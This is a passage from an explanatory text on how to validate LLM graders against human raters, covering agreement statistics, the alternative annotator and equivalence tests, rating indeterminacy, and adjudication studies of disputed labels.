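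These percentages also determine how often each labeller disagreed with the other two. The raters disagreed on 10 answers, the grader and the first rater on 5, and the grader and the second rater on 15. When three yes-or-no labels are not all the same, exactly one differs from the other two. The only counts that fit are 10 answers where the second rater was alone, 5 where the grader was alone and none where the first rater was alone. So whenever the raters disagreed, the grader's label matched the first rater's. The second rater may have been less careful, or the grader and the first rater may have read borderline answers in the same way. The agreement figures don't show whether the grader was right on the 5 answers where it contradicted both raters.

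Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used LLM graders for three jobs: checking whether a proposed formula was scientifically valid, how much of a hidden equation it recovered, and whether a formula written from memory matched the published one. For each job, they compared the grader with the majority label of five experts on 135 items. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, respectively. The 0.84 is a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its distance on the five-level recovery scale. All three were within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

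Comparing a grader's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two raters favours the grader, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose five raters are each right on 85% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 74.5% of items. Their majority will be right on 97.3%, so a grader that is also right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will agree with the majority on 83%. The alternative annotator test, covered in the next section, avoids this problem by scoring the grader and each rater against the same remaining raters.

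Agreement can also be weak. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It reaches 1 only if everyone gives identical scores. On a scale of 0 to 5, the ICC between the students' average scores and the LLMs' average scores was 0.91 for the similarity of two sentences, but only 0.58 for the quality of summaries.

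Disagreement among the students explains little of the low figure for summaries. The average of all 12 students had a reliability of 0.93 there, while the average of the six LLMs had 0.57. Averaging hides noise, so it helps to work back to individuals. If the average of k raters has reliability R, one rater has

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives about 0.53 for a single student and 0.18 for a single LLM. The LLMs' ratings differed from each other far more than the students' ratings did. These estimates are rough because they come from 25 summaries, but the difference is large.

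### Disagreement in one direction

A high kappa can conceal an error that matters a great deal to the result. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the grader decided whether a response contained inappropriate agreement with the user, and three of the authors labelled the same 299 responses:

| | Majority: inappropriate | Majority: not inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: inappropriate | 131 | 24 | 155 |
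| Grader: not inappropriate | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 131 | 168 | 299 |

The grader and the majority of raters agree on 275 of 299 responses, or 92%, and kappa is 0.84. In all 24 disagreements, the grader finds inappropriate agreement and the majority does not. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 24 going this way would be about 1 in 17 million. In total, the grader finds inappropriate agreement in 155 responses (52%) and the majority in 131 (44%), so a developer who used the grader to report how sycophantic a model is would publish a figure 8 percentage points higher than the raters would.

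The human rate also varied by rater, even after the raters had discussed their conflicts. One found inappropriate agreement in 46% of responses, another in 43% and the third in 37%. The grader's rate was 5 points above the strictest rater's and 15 above the most lenient rater's.

The paper links the grader's disagreements to ambiguous items. The grader disagreed with the majority more often when the raters had split two to one (6 of 28 items) than when they were unanimous (18 of 269). But 18 of the 24 disagreements were with all three raters, so ambiguity accounts for only a minority of them. The paper also suggests that the grader was applying a broader definition than the raters.

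A one-sided error does less damage when researchers use the grader to compare two conditions. The study's main use of the grader was of this kind. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised the measured rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. That is less than the 8-point gap between the grader and the raters, but a constant gap could not have produced it. On the counts above, the grader flags everything the majority flags, plus 24 of the other 168 responses, or 14.3%. If the majority's rate is p, the grader's rate is

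p + 0.143(1 − p)

When p rises by 10 points, the grader's figure rises by about 8.6, so this error would slightly understate the effect of a profile.

The argument depends on the 14.3% staying the same in both conditions. Suppose that profiles make responses warmer and that the grader sometimes scores warmth as agreement. The grader's scores would then rise even if the raters saw no increase in agreement. The researchers did not label the responses by condition, but they did include the conversation in the grader's input, and they acknowledge that its errors might depend on the context.

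### The ceiling on agreement

When a rater makes mistakes, a grader that makes none will disagree with the rater every time. Suppose a rater is right on 85% of yes-or-no items. Then:

| Grader | Accuracy | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the rater | 85% | 100% |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 85% |
| Grader whose errors are independent of the rater's | 90% | 78% |

The last figure is the share of items on which both are right plus the share on which both are wrong: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. The copy has the highest agreement of these graders but is the least accurate. Someone who chose a grader by its agreement with this rater would choose the copy, which could never correct the rater.

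On a yes-or-no item, exactly one of two conflicting labels is right. The difference in accuracy therefore depends only on the disputed items:

grader's accuracy − rater's accuracy = share of items where only the grader is right − share where only the rater is right

If a grader and a human rater agree on 85% of items, the grader's accuracy can be up to 15 points above or below the rater's. If the rater is right 85% of the time, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. To narrow that range, someone has to re-judge the items they disagree on, as in the adjudication studies covered in a later section.

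The equation also limits how much an override could raise or lower accuracy. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, the grader and the first rater disagreed on 5 of 400 answers, so their accuracy on that sample can differ by at most 1.25 percentage points. Choosing one over the other would barely change an average score, though it could matter to a student whose answer was among the five.

Comparing the grader's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with each other avoids part of the problem. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 74.5% of items. The perfect grader and the 90% grader would both agree with a rater more often than that. If all errors were independent and everyone were right more often than not, a grader that agreed with raters more often than they agreed with each other would have to be more accurate than they are.

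Shared bias reverses this result. Suppose a misconception leads every rater to the wrong label on 10 items in 100. Each rater also makes random slips, giving the opposite of their intended label 5% of the time. Two raters then agree on 90.5% of items. A grader that has the same misconception but never slips agrees with each rater on 95%, although it is right on only 90%. A perfect grader agrees with each rater on only 86%, so researchers using the standard study would reject it and approve the biased grader.

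### Scales, samples and averages

The reported agreement also depends on choices unrelated to the grader's quality, such as the rating scale. Li and colleagues had every student and LLM score each item on three scales. Over all 150 items, the ICC between the human and LLM averages was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so the number of available marks cannot explain the differences.

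The scale made more difference on some tasks, such as summaries, where the three figures were 0.58, 0.46 and 0.57. No scale was best on every task. Agreement was highest with 0 to 10 on open-ended questions from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues' test set) and with 0 to 100 on sentence similarity. Li and colleagues recommend 0 to 5 as the best scale on average, but 25 items per task are too few to establish that. Some graders also scored the same items differently when the scale changed. Mistral 7B, a small LLM, scored the MT-Bench answers on both 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, and its two sets of scores had an ICC of only 0.43 after rescaling.

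The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. The human and LLM averages were about 10% of the scale apart for both sentence similarity and summaries, but the ICC was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.58 for summaries. An error of half a mark lowers the ICC only a little when items range from terrible to excellent, but a lot when nearly all are fairly good. Combining dissimilar tasks raises the ICC. The pooled figure was 0.853, although three of the six tasks had ICCs below 0.6.

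Stratified samples, in which researchers fix the number of items of each kind, can be misleading too. Chauhan and colleagues included 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers for each dataset and model. This guarantees enough incorrect answers to test the grader on, but they may be much rarer in the full set. The difference matters most if researchers use the grader's own labels to select the correct and incorrect answers for the sample.

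Checking equal numbers of a grader's passes and failures can overstate its agreement with human raters when passes are much more common. For example, a grader might pass 900 of 1,000 answers and fail 100, and raters would confirm 97% of the passes and 97% of the failures. In a sample of 100 passes and all 100 failures, the grader would appear to catch 97 of 100 wrong answers, with a kappa of 0.94. In the full set, however, 27 of the passes and 97 of the failures are wrong answers, so the grader has caught 97 of 124, or 78%, and its kappa is 0.85. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each part of the sample by its share of the full set.

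Agreement on individual items also differs from agreement on averages. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three LLM graders rated the responses for five traits, including verbosity and caution, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The people agreed only modestly on single responses, with ICCs between 0.18 and 0.43. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the human and LLM averages had a mean correlation of 0.51 across the traits, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution.

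The ICCs compare people with each other on single responses, whereas the correlations compare people with graders on whole models, so the difference between 0.18–0.43 and 0.51 does not show a rise in agreement. The human scores were based on a median of 37 ratings per model, which reduces random error but not shared bias.

The verbosity ratings may contain such a bias. The graders' average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, against 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras attributes this difference to LLM graders' known bias towards length. But some of it probably comes from noise in the human averages, whose reliability of only 0.31 limits their correlation with anything else to about √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for this noise raises the human correlation to 0.44/0.56, or 0.79, which is not far below 0.87. The correction is imprecise with only 25 models, but the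 graders may have relied on length only a little more than people did.

Graders can agree closely on averages while disagreeing on individual answers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases and had three LLM graders mark all the answers. The graders ranked the three models in the same order overall. On individual questions, all three gave the same ranking only 35% of the time, and the average Kendall's tau between them (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) was about 0.56. Someone compiling a leaderboard can reasonably rely on the overall ranking if the graders share no bias. Question-level agreement matters more for an override, because an override changes the label of a particular item.

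### Raters who see the grader's verdict first

Raters who have already seen a grader's verdict tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. This raises measured agreement without improving the grader. Suppose a grader and its raters would independently agree on 80% of items, and the raters adopt the grader's verdict on 34% of the rest, the rate in Zheng and colleagues' test. Measured agreement would then be about 87%.

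Anchoring also leads raters to repeat the grader's errors. When a rater accepts a wrong verdict, the two labels match and the error no longer shows up as a disagreement. Later studies that use these labels as the reference will count the wrong verdict as correct.

In a study by Patel and colleagues, three people with experience marking business cases each wrote their own rubric and used it to score a model's answer on ten assignments, before seeing the automatic rubric and score. Their independent scores had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) of 0.54 with the grader's. Afterwards, they rated 96% of the grader's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred the grader's score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

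The contrast between 0.54 and 96% does not measure anchoring, because the two figures measure different things. A marker can give an answer 60%, see that another marker gave it 75%, and find both marks defensible. The markers had also written different rubrics, so the low correlation partly reflects different criteria. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to see the grader's verdict before or after giving their own, and ask both groups for the same kind of score.

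The acceptance rate alone would have been misleadingly favourable. In the blind scoring, the grader was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the markers. The markers also often disagreed with each other. Only 47% of pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other, compared with 40% of pairs of a human and an automatic score, and for one answer the human scores ran from 0% to 100%. These figures are rough because they come from only ten assignments, but the grader had not influenced the human scores.

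### Separating grader effects from item effects

A single agreement figure mixes several kinds of disagreement. Suppose a rater gives four essays 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10. One grader gives them 2, 3, 5 and 6, and another gives them 6, 3, 9 and 6. Both graders are two marks off on every essay. The first is always two marks low, so it ranks the essays exactly as the rater did, and adding two marks to each score would remove the disagreement. The second is too high on two essays and too low on the other two, so no fixed adjustment would bring its scores closer to the rater's on average.

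Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a way to tell such patterns apart. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, and their method is a form of regression. It assumes that a continuous hidden score φ lies behind each mark, and that a series of cut-off points turns φ into a mark from 1 to 10. The hidden score is a sum of separate effects:

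φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(item) + β₄(grader, item)

Here β₀ is the overall average, and "grader" covers both human and automated markers. β₁ measures how generous each grader is, β₂ how well each tested model does, and β₃ whether a question tends to get high or low marks. β₄ measures whether a particular grader is unusually harsh or generous on a particular question. Estimating β₄ requires several answers to each question. In Dubois and colleagues' example, two models answer four questions 25 times each.

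The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. It also lets researchers test a grader while they use it. They can estimate the grader's leniency from the same data they use to compare two models, or add a term for each combination of grader and model to see whether a grader is biased towards models from its own family.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated marks. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure for any number of raters, was below zero for these marks, which would normally suggest that the markers could not mark reliably. But in the regression, the human markers were consistently more generous than the automated ones, and β₄ was close to zero. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers subtracted each marker's own effect, because most of the disagreement had come from a constant difference in generosity.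 The simulation shows that the method can find such a pattern, but it does not show whether real graders behave this way.

A developer can use the result to decide what kind of repair to try. If the grader is uniformly strict, changing the prompt or applying a fixed adjustment may be enough. If β₄ is large, the grader probably interprets some questions differently from the raters, and someone will have to review those questions.

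The regression does not show whether the grader or the human rater is right. In the simplest version, with one rater and one grader, Dubois and colleagues code the grader as +1 and the rater as −1. Swapping the codes reverses the sign of β₁ and changes nothing else, so the same estimate could mean a strict grader or a generous rater. Treating the human marks as correct is the researcher's decision.

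A bias shared by every marker is even harder to find, because β₁ and β₄ only measure differences between markers. If every marker gives too many marks to the answers to one question because those answers are long, the excess goes into β₃, and the question looks easy. Researchers can add answer length to the equation to test whether marks rise with it. Whether marks should rise with length depends on the rubric and on evidence about the answers from sources other than those markers.

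## Tests that compare a grader with a panel of raters

A majority vote hides disagreement, because it produces the same gold label whether the raters split two to one or all agreed. Two kinds of test avoid this by keeping every rater's labels and checking whether the grader agrees with the other raters about as well as a person does. A grader that passes can reasonably take one rater's place. Passing does not show that the grader is right when it contradicts the panel, because both kinds of test use the panel's labels as the standard.

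### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no agreed score marks a grader as good enough. Nobody can say, for example, whether an F1 score of 0.6 justifies replacing people. Their test compares the grader with each rater in turn ("annotator" is their word for a rater):

1. Set one rater, j, aside.
2. On each item, score both the grader and rater j by how well they match the remaining raters. For labels, the score is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical marks, it depends on the typical distance from the remaining raters' marks.
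3. Compute ρᵍⱼ, the share of items on which the grader scores at least as well as rater j, and ρʰⱼ, the share on which rater j scores at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether rater j's lead over the grader, d̄ⱼ = ρʰⱼ − ρᵍⱼ, is smaller than a margin ε. If it is significantly smaller, the grader "wins" against rater j.
5. Repeat this for every rater.

The test statistic is that of an ordinary paired t-test,

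t = (d̄ⱼ − ε) / (sⱼ / √n)

where n is the number of items and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The winning rate is

ω = (raters the grader wins against) / (all raters)

and the grader passes if ω is at least 0.5.

The margin, ε, allows for the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled, such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. Without a margin, a grader would pass only if it were shown to be better than the raters, and one exactly as good as them would nearly always fail. But the suggested values allow the largest shortfall against the best raters. With ε at 0.2, a grader can win against an expert even if the expert was closer to the other raters on 10 more items in every 100 than the grader was.

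The choice of margin, ε, often determines the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four LLMs, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, but they failed on every dataset but one with ε below 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters, since with two the test only shows which rater the grader agrees with more. They found that 50 to 100 items per rater are usually enough when ε is 0.2, and that an ε of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters each judged only 10 pairs of texts, which made the winning rate uninformative. The paper instead reports the average of ρᵍⱼ over all raters, which Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability and recommend for comparing graders.

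### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, raters A, B and C and a grader each label the same 100 answers correct or incorrect. All four agree on 73 answers. On 8, the grader disagrees with all three raters. On the other 19, one rater disagrees with everyone else, including the grader: A on 2, B on 7 and C on 10.

Take an answer on which B stands alone. With B set aside, the grader matches both remaining raters and B matches neither, so the grader is closer. With A set aside, A and the grader have given the same label, so they tie. On an answer where the grader stands alone, it loses to whichever rater is set aside. With crowdworkers and a margin of 0.1, the results are:

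| Rater set aside | Rater closer | Grader closer | Tie | p-value | Grader wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 90 | 0.10 | No |
| B | 8 | 7 | 85 | 0.011 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.003 | Yes |

For A, ρʰ is 0.98 and ρᵍ is 0.92, so A leads by 0.06. The standard deviation is 0.312 and the standard error is 0.0312, so t = (0.06 − 0.10) / 0.0312 = −1.28. This is too high to rule out a true lead of 0.1 or more.

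Making several comparisons raises the risk of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three raters, the limits for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The p-values for C and B meet these limits, but the one for A does not. The winning rate is therefore 2/3, and the grader passes. It would win against none of the raters with a margin of 0 and against all three with a margin of 0.15.

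The grader's average advantage probability is 0.92. It falls short of 1 only because the grader contradicted the whole panel on 8 answers. If the raters shared a misconception about those answers and the grader was right on all 8, it would still score 0.92, while a grader that repeated the panel's mistake would score 1.

Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The best possible grader under their test always gives the panel's majority vote for labels and the panel's average for numerical marks. They intend this, because they assume that nobody has true labels and use the panel's collective answer to approximate them.

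### Results of the test

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except the expert comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. On SummEval, a set of ratings of summaries, no LLM passed with instructions alone, but some passed when the prompt included four worked examples.

Whether a grader passes depends on the panel as much as on the grader. In one task, crowdworkers chose which of 16 relationships linked two words, such as "shark" and "sharp". GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items, but it passed because two crowdworkers agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, winning against none of the experts even with the wider margin. Each expert had also judged fewer items, which makes it harder to pass.

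Someone could exploit such a test by recruiting careless raters for the grader to beat. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agree and to use a margin of 0.1 or less if agreement is low.

A grader can also pass by always giving the most common mark. Experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top mark for factual consistency with the source article. A grader that gave every summary the top mark would tie on at least 89% of items and pass. Mistral 7B, the only LLM with similarly lopsided marks, was also the only one to pass on factual consistency. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If 89 of 100 summaries get a 5 and two get a 3, each 5 has a weight of about 1.1 and each 3 a weight of 50.

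The results also varied between questions about the same item. On photographs of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Passing on one question therefore doesn't justify using a grader for another.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, used the test in a study of whether a two-hour workshop on AI improved how students at a French middle school used chatbots to solve science problems. GPT-4o marked the students' written answers from 0 to 2. Before using all of its marks, the researchers had people mark a random sample of about 10% of the answers and required the grader to meet criteria they had set in advance.

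GPT-4o had a winning rate of 1. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.740 among the human markers and 0.752 with GPT-4o included. GPT-4o then marked the full set, and the students who had attended the workshop scored modestly higher.

This is a sensible use of the test because GPT-4o replaced marking that people would otherwise have had to do, and the study compared groups of students instead of relying on any one mark. GPT-4o also had a winning rate of 1 on a second task, judging the chatbots' responses, and Clerc and colleagues write that it "outperformed each held-out human annotator". But with a margin above zero, a winning rate of 1 shows only that the grader was not much worse than any of them.

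### Testing for equivalence

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, start from a different idea: if a grader behaves like a rater, swapping it for one should leave the panel's agreement about the same. They compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The test then replaces one rater's labels with the grader's, recomputes alpha, and repeats this for every rater. The whole procedure is run on many random samples of the items to see how much alpha varies.

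The lack of a significant difference between the two alphas does not show that the grader is as good as a rater. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures the evidence against this. With few items there is little evidence either way, so even a bad grader may show no significant difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the difference is larger than some margin Δ, and the researcher has to show that it is smaller. He and colleagues use the two one-sided tests procedure:

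t₁ = (x₁ − x₂ − Δ) / SE

t₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + Δ) / SE

Here x₁ is the average alpha with the grader in the panel, x₂ is the alpha of the human panel, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The panels count as equivalent only if t₁ is clearly below zero and t₂ is clearly above zero.

The two kinds of test can give opposite answers. Suppose alpha changes by 0.02 and the margin is 0.05. If the standard error is 0.05, an ordinary test shows no significant difference (t = 0.4), but the equivalence test also fails because the true change could easily exceed the margin. If the standard error is 0.01, the ordinary test shows a significant difference (t = 2) and the equivalence test passes (t₁ = −3, t₂ = 7), so the difference is real but too small to matter.

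He and colleagues derive their margin from people. They have two separate groups of raters label the same items, and set Δ to a fraction of the difference between the groups' alphas. They tested GPT-4o mini on two datasets. In each, they also replaced raters with random labels as a control:

| | Human alpha | Alpha with grader | Alpha with random labels | Margin | Equivalence p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
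| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Truth of political statements (PolitiFact) | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.155 |

The p-values are for the grader, which passed the equivalence test on films and failed it on political statements, although alpha barely changed in either case. He et al. attribute the failure to small margins and greater variability. The PolitiFact margin of 0.034 had a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, so it was probably close to zero in some of them. A failed equivalence test means that the test didn't show the grader to be close enough to people, not that the grader differs from them.

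The control shows that even a useless grader could pass this test when the panel is large. On the political statements, where each panel had 43 raters, random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the average margin. He and colleagues show mathematically that replacing one rater has less effect as the panel grows.

The p-values probably also overstate the evidence. The formula treats each resample of the items as a new observation, although resampling the same labels adds no information about the grader. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues drew more resamples.

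*AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that this equivalence test and the alternative annotator test measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable. The alternative annotator test is a non-inferiority test, which a grader passes if it is not too much worse than a rater. An equivalence test also fails a grader that is too much better. A grader more consistent than any person could fail it by raising the panel's agreement beyond the margin.

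### What a pass justifies

Passing the alternative annotator test justifies using the grader in place of one more rater of the same kind, to judge the same quality on similar items. The test suits a researcher deciding whether to hire another crowdworker.

Overriding a rater requires more evidence than passing the test. In the worked case, the grader passed and won against B. But on the 15 answers where B and the grader disagreed and the other two raters agreed with each other, those two agreed with B on 8 and with the grader on 7. Letting the grader override B on those answers would move the labels slightly further from the panel. Overriding A would do much more harm, because the other raters agreed with A on 8 answers out of 10.

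If the rating is meant to capture a group's typical judgement, a stricter version of the test could support overriding a single rater. The researcher would set the margin to zero and show that the grader is closer than that rater to the other raters on the disputed items. This would be useful where only one person labels each item. If several people have labelled an item, the majority can overrule a dissenting rater, so no grader is needed.

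Neither test can support letting a grader override the panel. In the alternative annotator test, contradicting raters who all agree counts against the grader even if the grader is right. The test can't show how often the grader is right in these cases. Estimating that requires further evidence or assumptions about how the raters' errors are related.

Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that compares the grader and the raters with known answers, such as an exam key, and sets the margin to zero. This variant shows how many people the grader beats, which the human average can hide. If an LLM scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the LLM beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. Because the known answers replace the raters as the standard, a grader can gain by contradicting all the raters when they are wrong.

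### When more than one rating is reasonable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that for many items the instructions allow more than one reasonable rating, so panel members can disagree without any of them being wrong. They call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the item lacks context, as when a remark would be an insult between strangers but a joke between friends, or because the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" or "helpful" partly undefined.

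A single rater may think that two answers are reasonable, which differs from ordinary disagreement, where each rater is sure of a different answer. Most studies use forced choice, so the rater must pick one answer and the study never records that the other was also acceptable. The alternative annotator test normally uses forced-choice labels, so it has the same problem.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, which contains every option that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question, a rater can answer "yes", "no" or "yes and no". Graders can answer in the same way.

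The relation between the two kinds of rating is simple to write down:

O = Fθ

Ω = Λθ

θ lists the share of raters who would give each response set. F describes how raters who accept several options choose one when forced to, and O is the resulting split of forced choices. Λ records which options each response set contains, so Ω gives the share of raters who accept each option. These shares can add up to more than 100%, because some raters accept both.

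### One ambiguous answer, rated two ways

The Tudor answer lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without ordinals. A hypothetical panel of 100 raters grades it using a rubric that doesn't specify how much detail an answer needs. Of the 100, 25 consider only "correct" reasonable, 45 consider only "incorrect" reasonable, and 30 would accept either. When forced to choose, half of those 30 pick "correct".

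Two graders judge the answer many times. Grader X has the same views as the raters, but it picks "correct" whenever it finds both labels reasonable. Grader Y never finds both labels reasonable.

| | Only "correct" | Only "incorrect" | Either | Forced choice: correct / incorrect | Accept "correct" / accept "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 25% | 45% | 30% | 40% / 60% | 55% / 75% |
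| Grader X | 25% | 45% | 30% | 55% / 45% | 55% / 75% |
| Grader Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% / 60% | 40% / 60% |

Under forced choice, the gold label is "incorrect". Grader Y usually gives that label and grader X usually doesn't, so a researcher would choose Y. Even comparing the full percentages would favour Y, because it reproduces the raters' 40/60 split exactly.

The result reverses when the graders are compared on response sets. Guerdan and colleagues measure the squared distance between the shares in the last column, which is zero for X and (0.55 − 0.40)² + (0.75 − 0.60)² = 0.045 for Y. Grader X judges the answer as the raters do and differs only in how it breaks ties.

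The raters' forced choices alone could not have shown this. A 40/60 split could come from raters who are all certain, from the mixture above, or from 80 raters who would accept either label and 20 who would accept only "incorrect". Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when several options seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable would fully specify a yes-or-no task.

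Response sets also let whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat doubtful cases. A lenient examiner might pass the Tudor answer because more than half of the raters accept "correct", while a strict one might fail it because three quarters accept "incorrect". With forced choice, the decision depends on which label the raters who accept both happened to pick.

### Choosing a grader by its gold-label agreement

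Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight LLMs and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They ran each LLM ten times on every item and asked for both forced choices and response sets. Then they chose the best grader by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is.

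The LLMs differed widely in which option they picked when they would have accepted either. For the fluency of summaries, the researchers estimated that graders that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the LLM.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most closely with the human gold labels, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight graders. When the graders were judged by response sets, Mistral Small was the best at making the same filtering decisions as people, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse. On other tasks, the choice of measure made no difference. For one set of sentence pairs, the same grader ranked first both by Cohen's kappa and by the accuracy of its estimate of how common the property was.

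The 30% figure depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only their forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and applied the same rate to every item in a task. The size of the loss depends on this rate, and gold-label agreement became a less reliable guide as the rate rose.

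Some of the problem remained even with the rate set to zero, meaning that no human rater who chose the negative option would have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a forced-choice measure, but its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than the best grader's. The graders' own tie-breaking was enough to cause this.

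Researchers who already have forced-choice data can keep it and collect response sets for a small sample of items. When Guerdan and colleagues simulated collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets for only 100 items, they could estimate how raters break ties and choose a grader almost as well as with response sets for every item. Response sets require more thought from each rater, which may raise the cost. The method covers only fixed options, so it doesn't apply to ratings on a continuous scale.

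### What an override can correct on an ambiguous item

If two labels are both reasonable, a rater who chose one of them made no mistake, and an override only replaces one defensible label with another. Such overrides can still change a study's results. Suppose that one answer in ten is like the Tudor answer, and that the raters pass 40% of these while grader X passes 55%. Letting X override the raters would raise the overall pass rate by 1.5 percentage points.

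In fairness, two students who write the same answer should get the same mark. Letting a consistent grader override the raters would achieve this, but so would a written rule about ordinals, which the examiner can choose openly and students can read. The rule would also remove the ambiguity in the item, so a rater who broke it would be making a mistake that a grader could catch.

A better argument for letting a grader question ratings on ambiguous items is that several labels may be reasonable without all of them being so. If an essay could fairly get a 3 or a 4 out of 5, a rater who gives it a 1 has probably misread something. In the full version of their model, Guerdan and colleagues separate such errors from tie-breaking. They distinguish the options a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from those the rater actually endorsed. A grader that returns a response set, here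 3 and 4, could accept either score and flag only the 1.

Such a flag is reliable only if the grader can recognise which labels are reasonable. Calderon and colleagues note that in rating hate speech, often only one rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that a remark is offensive. If the grader's response set leaves out that reading, the rater's label will look like a slip, and an override would erase the most informative label on the item. Counting how many raters accept the label would not show whether it is a slip or a minority view, because both are rare.

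Asking the rater again is a better check, if they don't see the grader's verdict. A rater who pressed the wrong key or misread a line will usually change the label, while one who holds a minority view will usually repeat it and can explain why.

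## Adjudication studies of who is right in a disagreement

Agreement rates and panel tests do not show who is right when a grader contradicts a rater. In an adjudication study, researchers collect the items that the grader and the rater labeled differently, and a third-party adjudicator decides which label is correct. This design bears more directly on overrides than any other, because an override changes only disputed items. The design also has a flaw that microbiologists were already debating in the late 1990s.

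### Wins, losses and the accuracy gap

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested LLMs on sentences from online comments. Crowdworkers had labelled each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it or no argument. On 200 sentences about the minimum wage, GPT-4o disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels 31 times and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, 35 times. The researchers then reviewed every disputed sentence:

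| | Disputed | Only the LLM right | Only the crowdworkers right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 | 21 | 4 |

In 42% of GPT-4o's apparent errors, the crowdworkers were wrong and GPT-4o was right. That is a serious problem for anyone using the labels to rank models, but it does not justify letting GPT-4o overrule the crowdworkers, because doing so would have corrected 13 labels and made 17 correct ones wrong.

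The same counts give the difference in accuracy, since only items that one side gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If only the grader is right on w of N items (its wins) and only the rater is right on l (its losses), then:

accuracy gap = (w − l) / N

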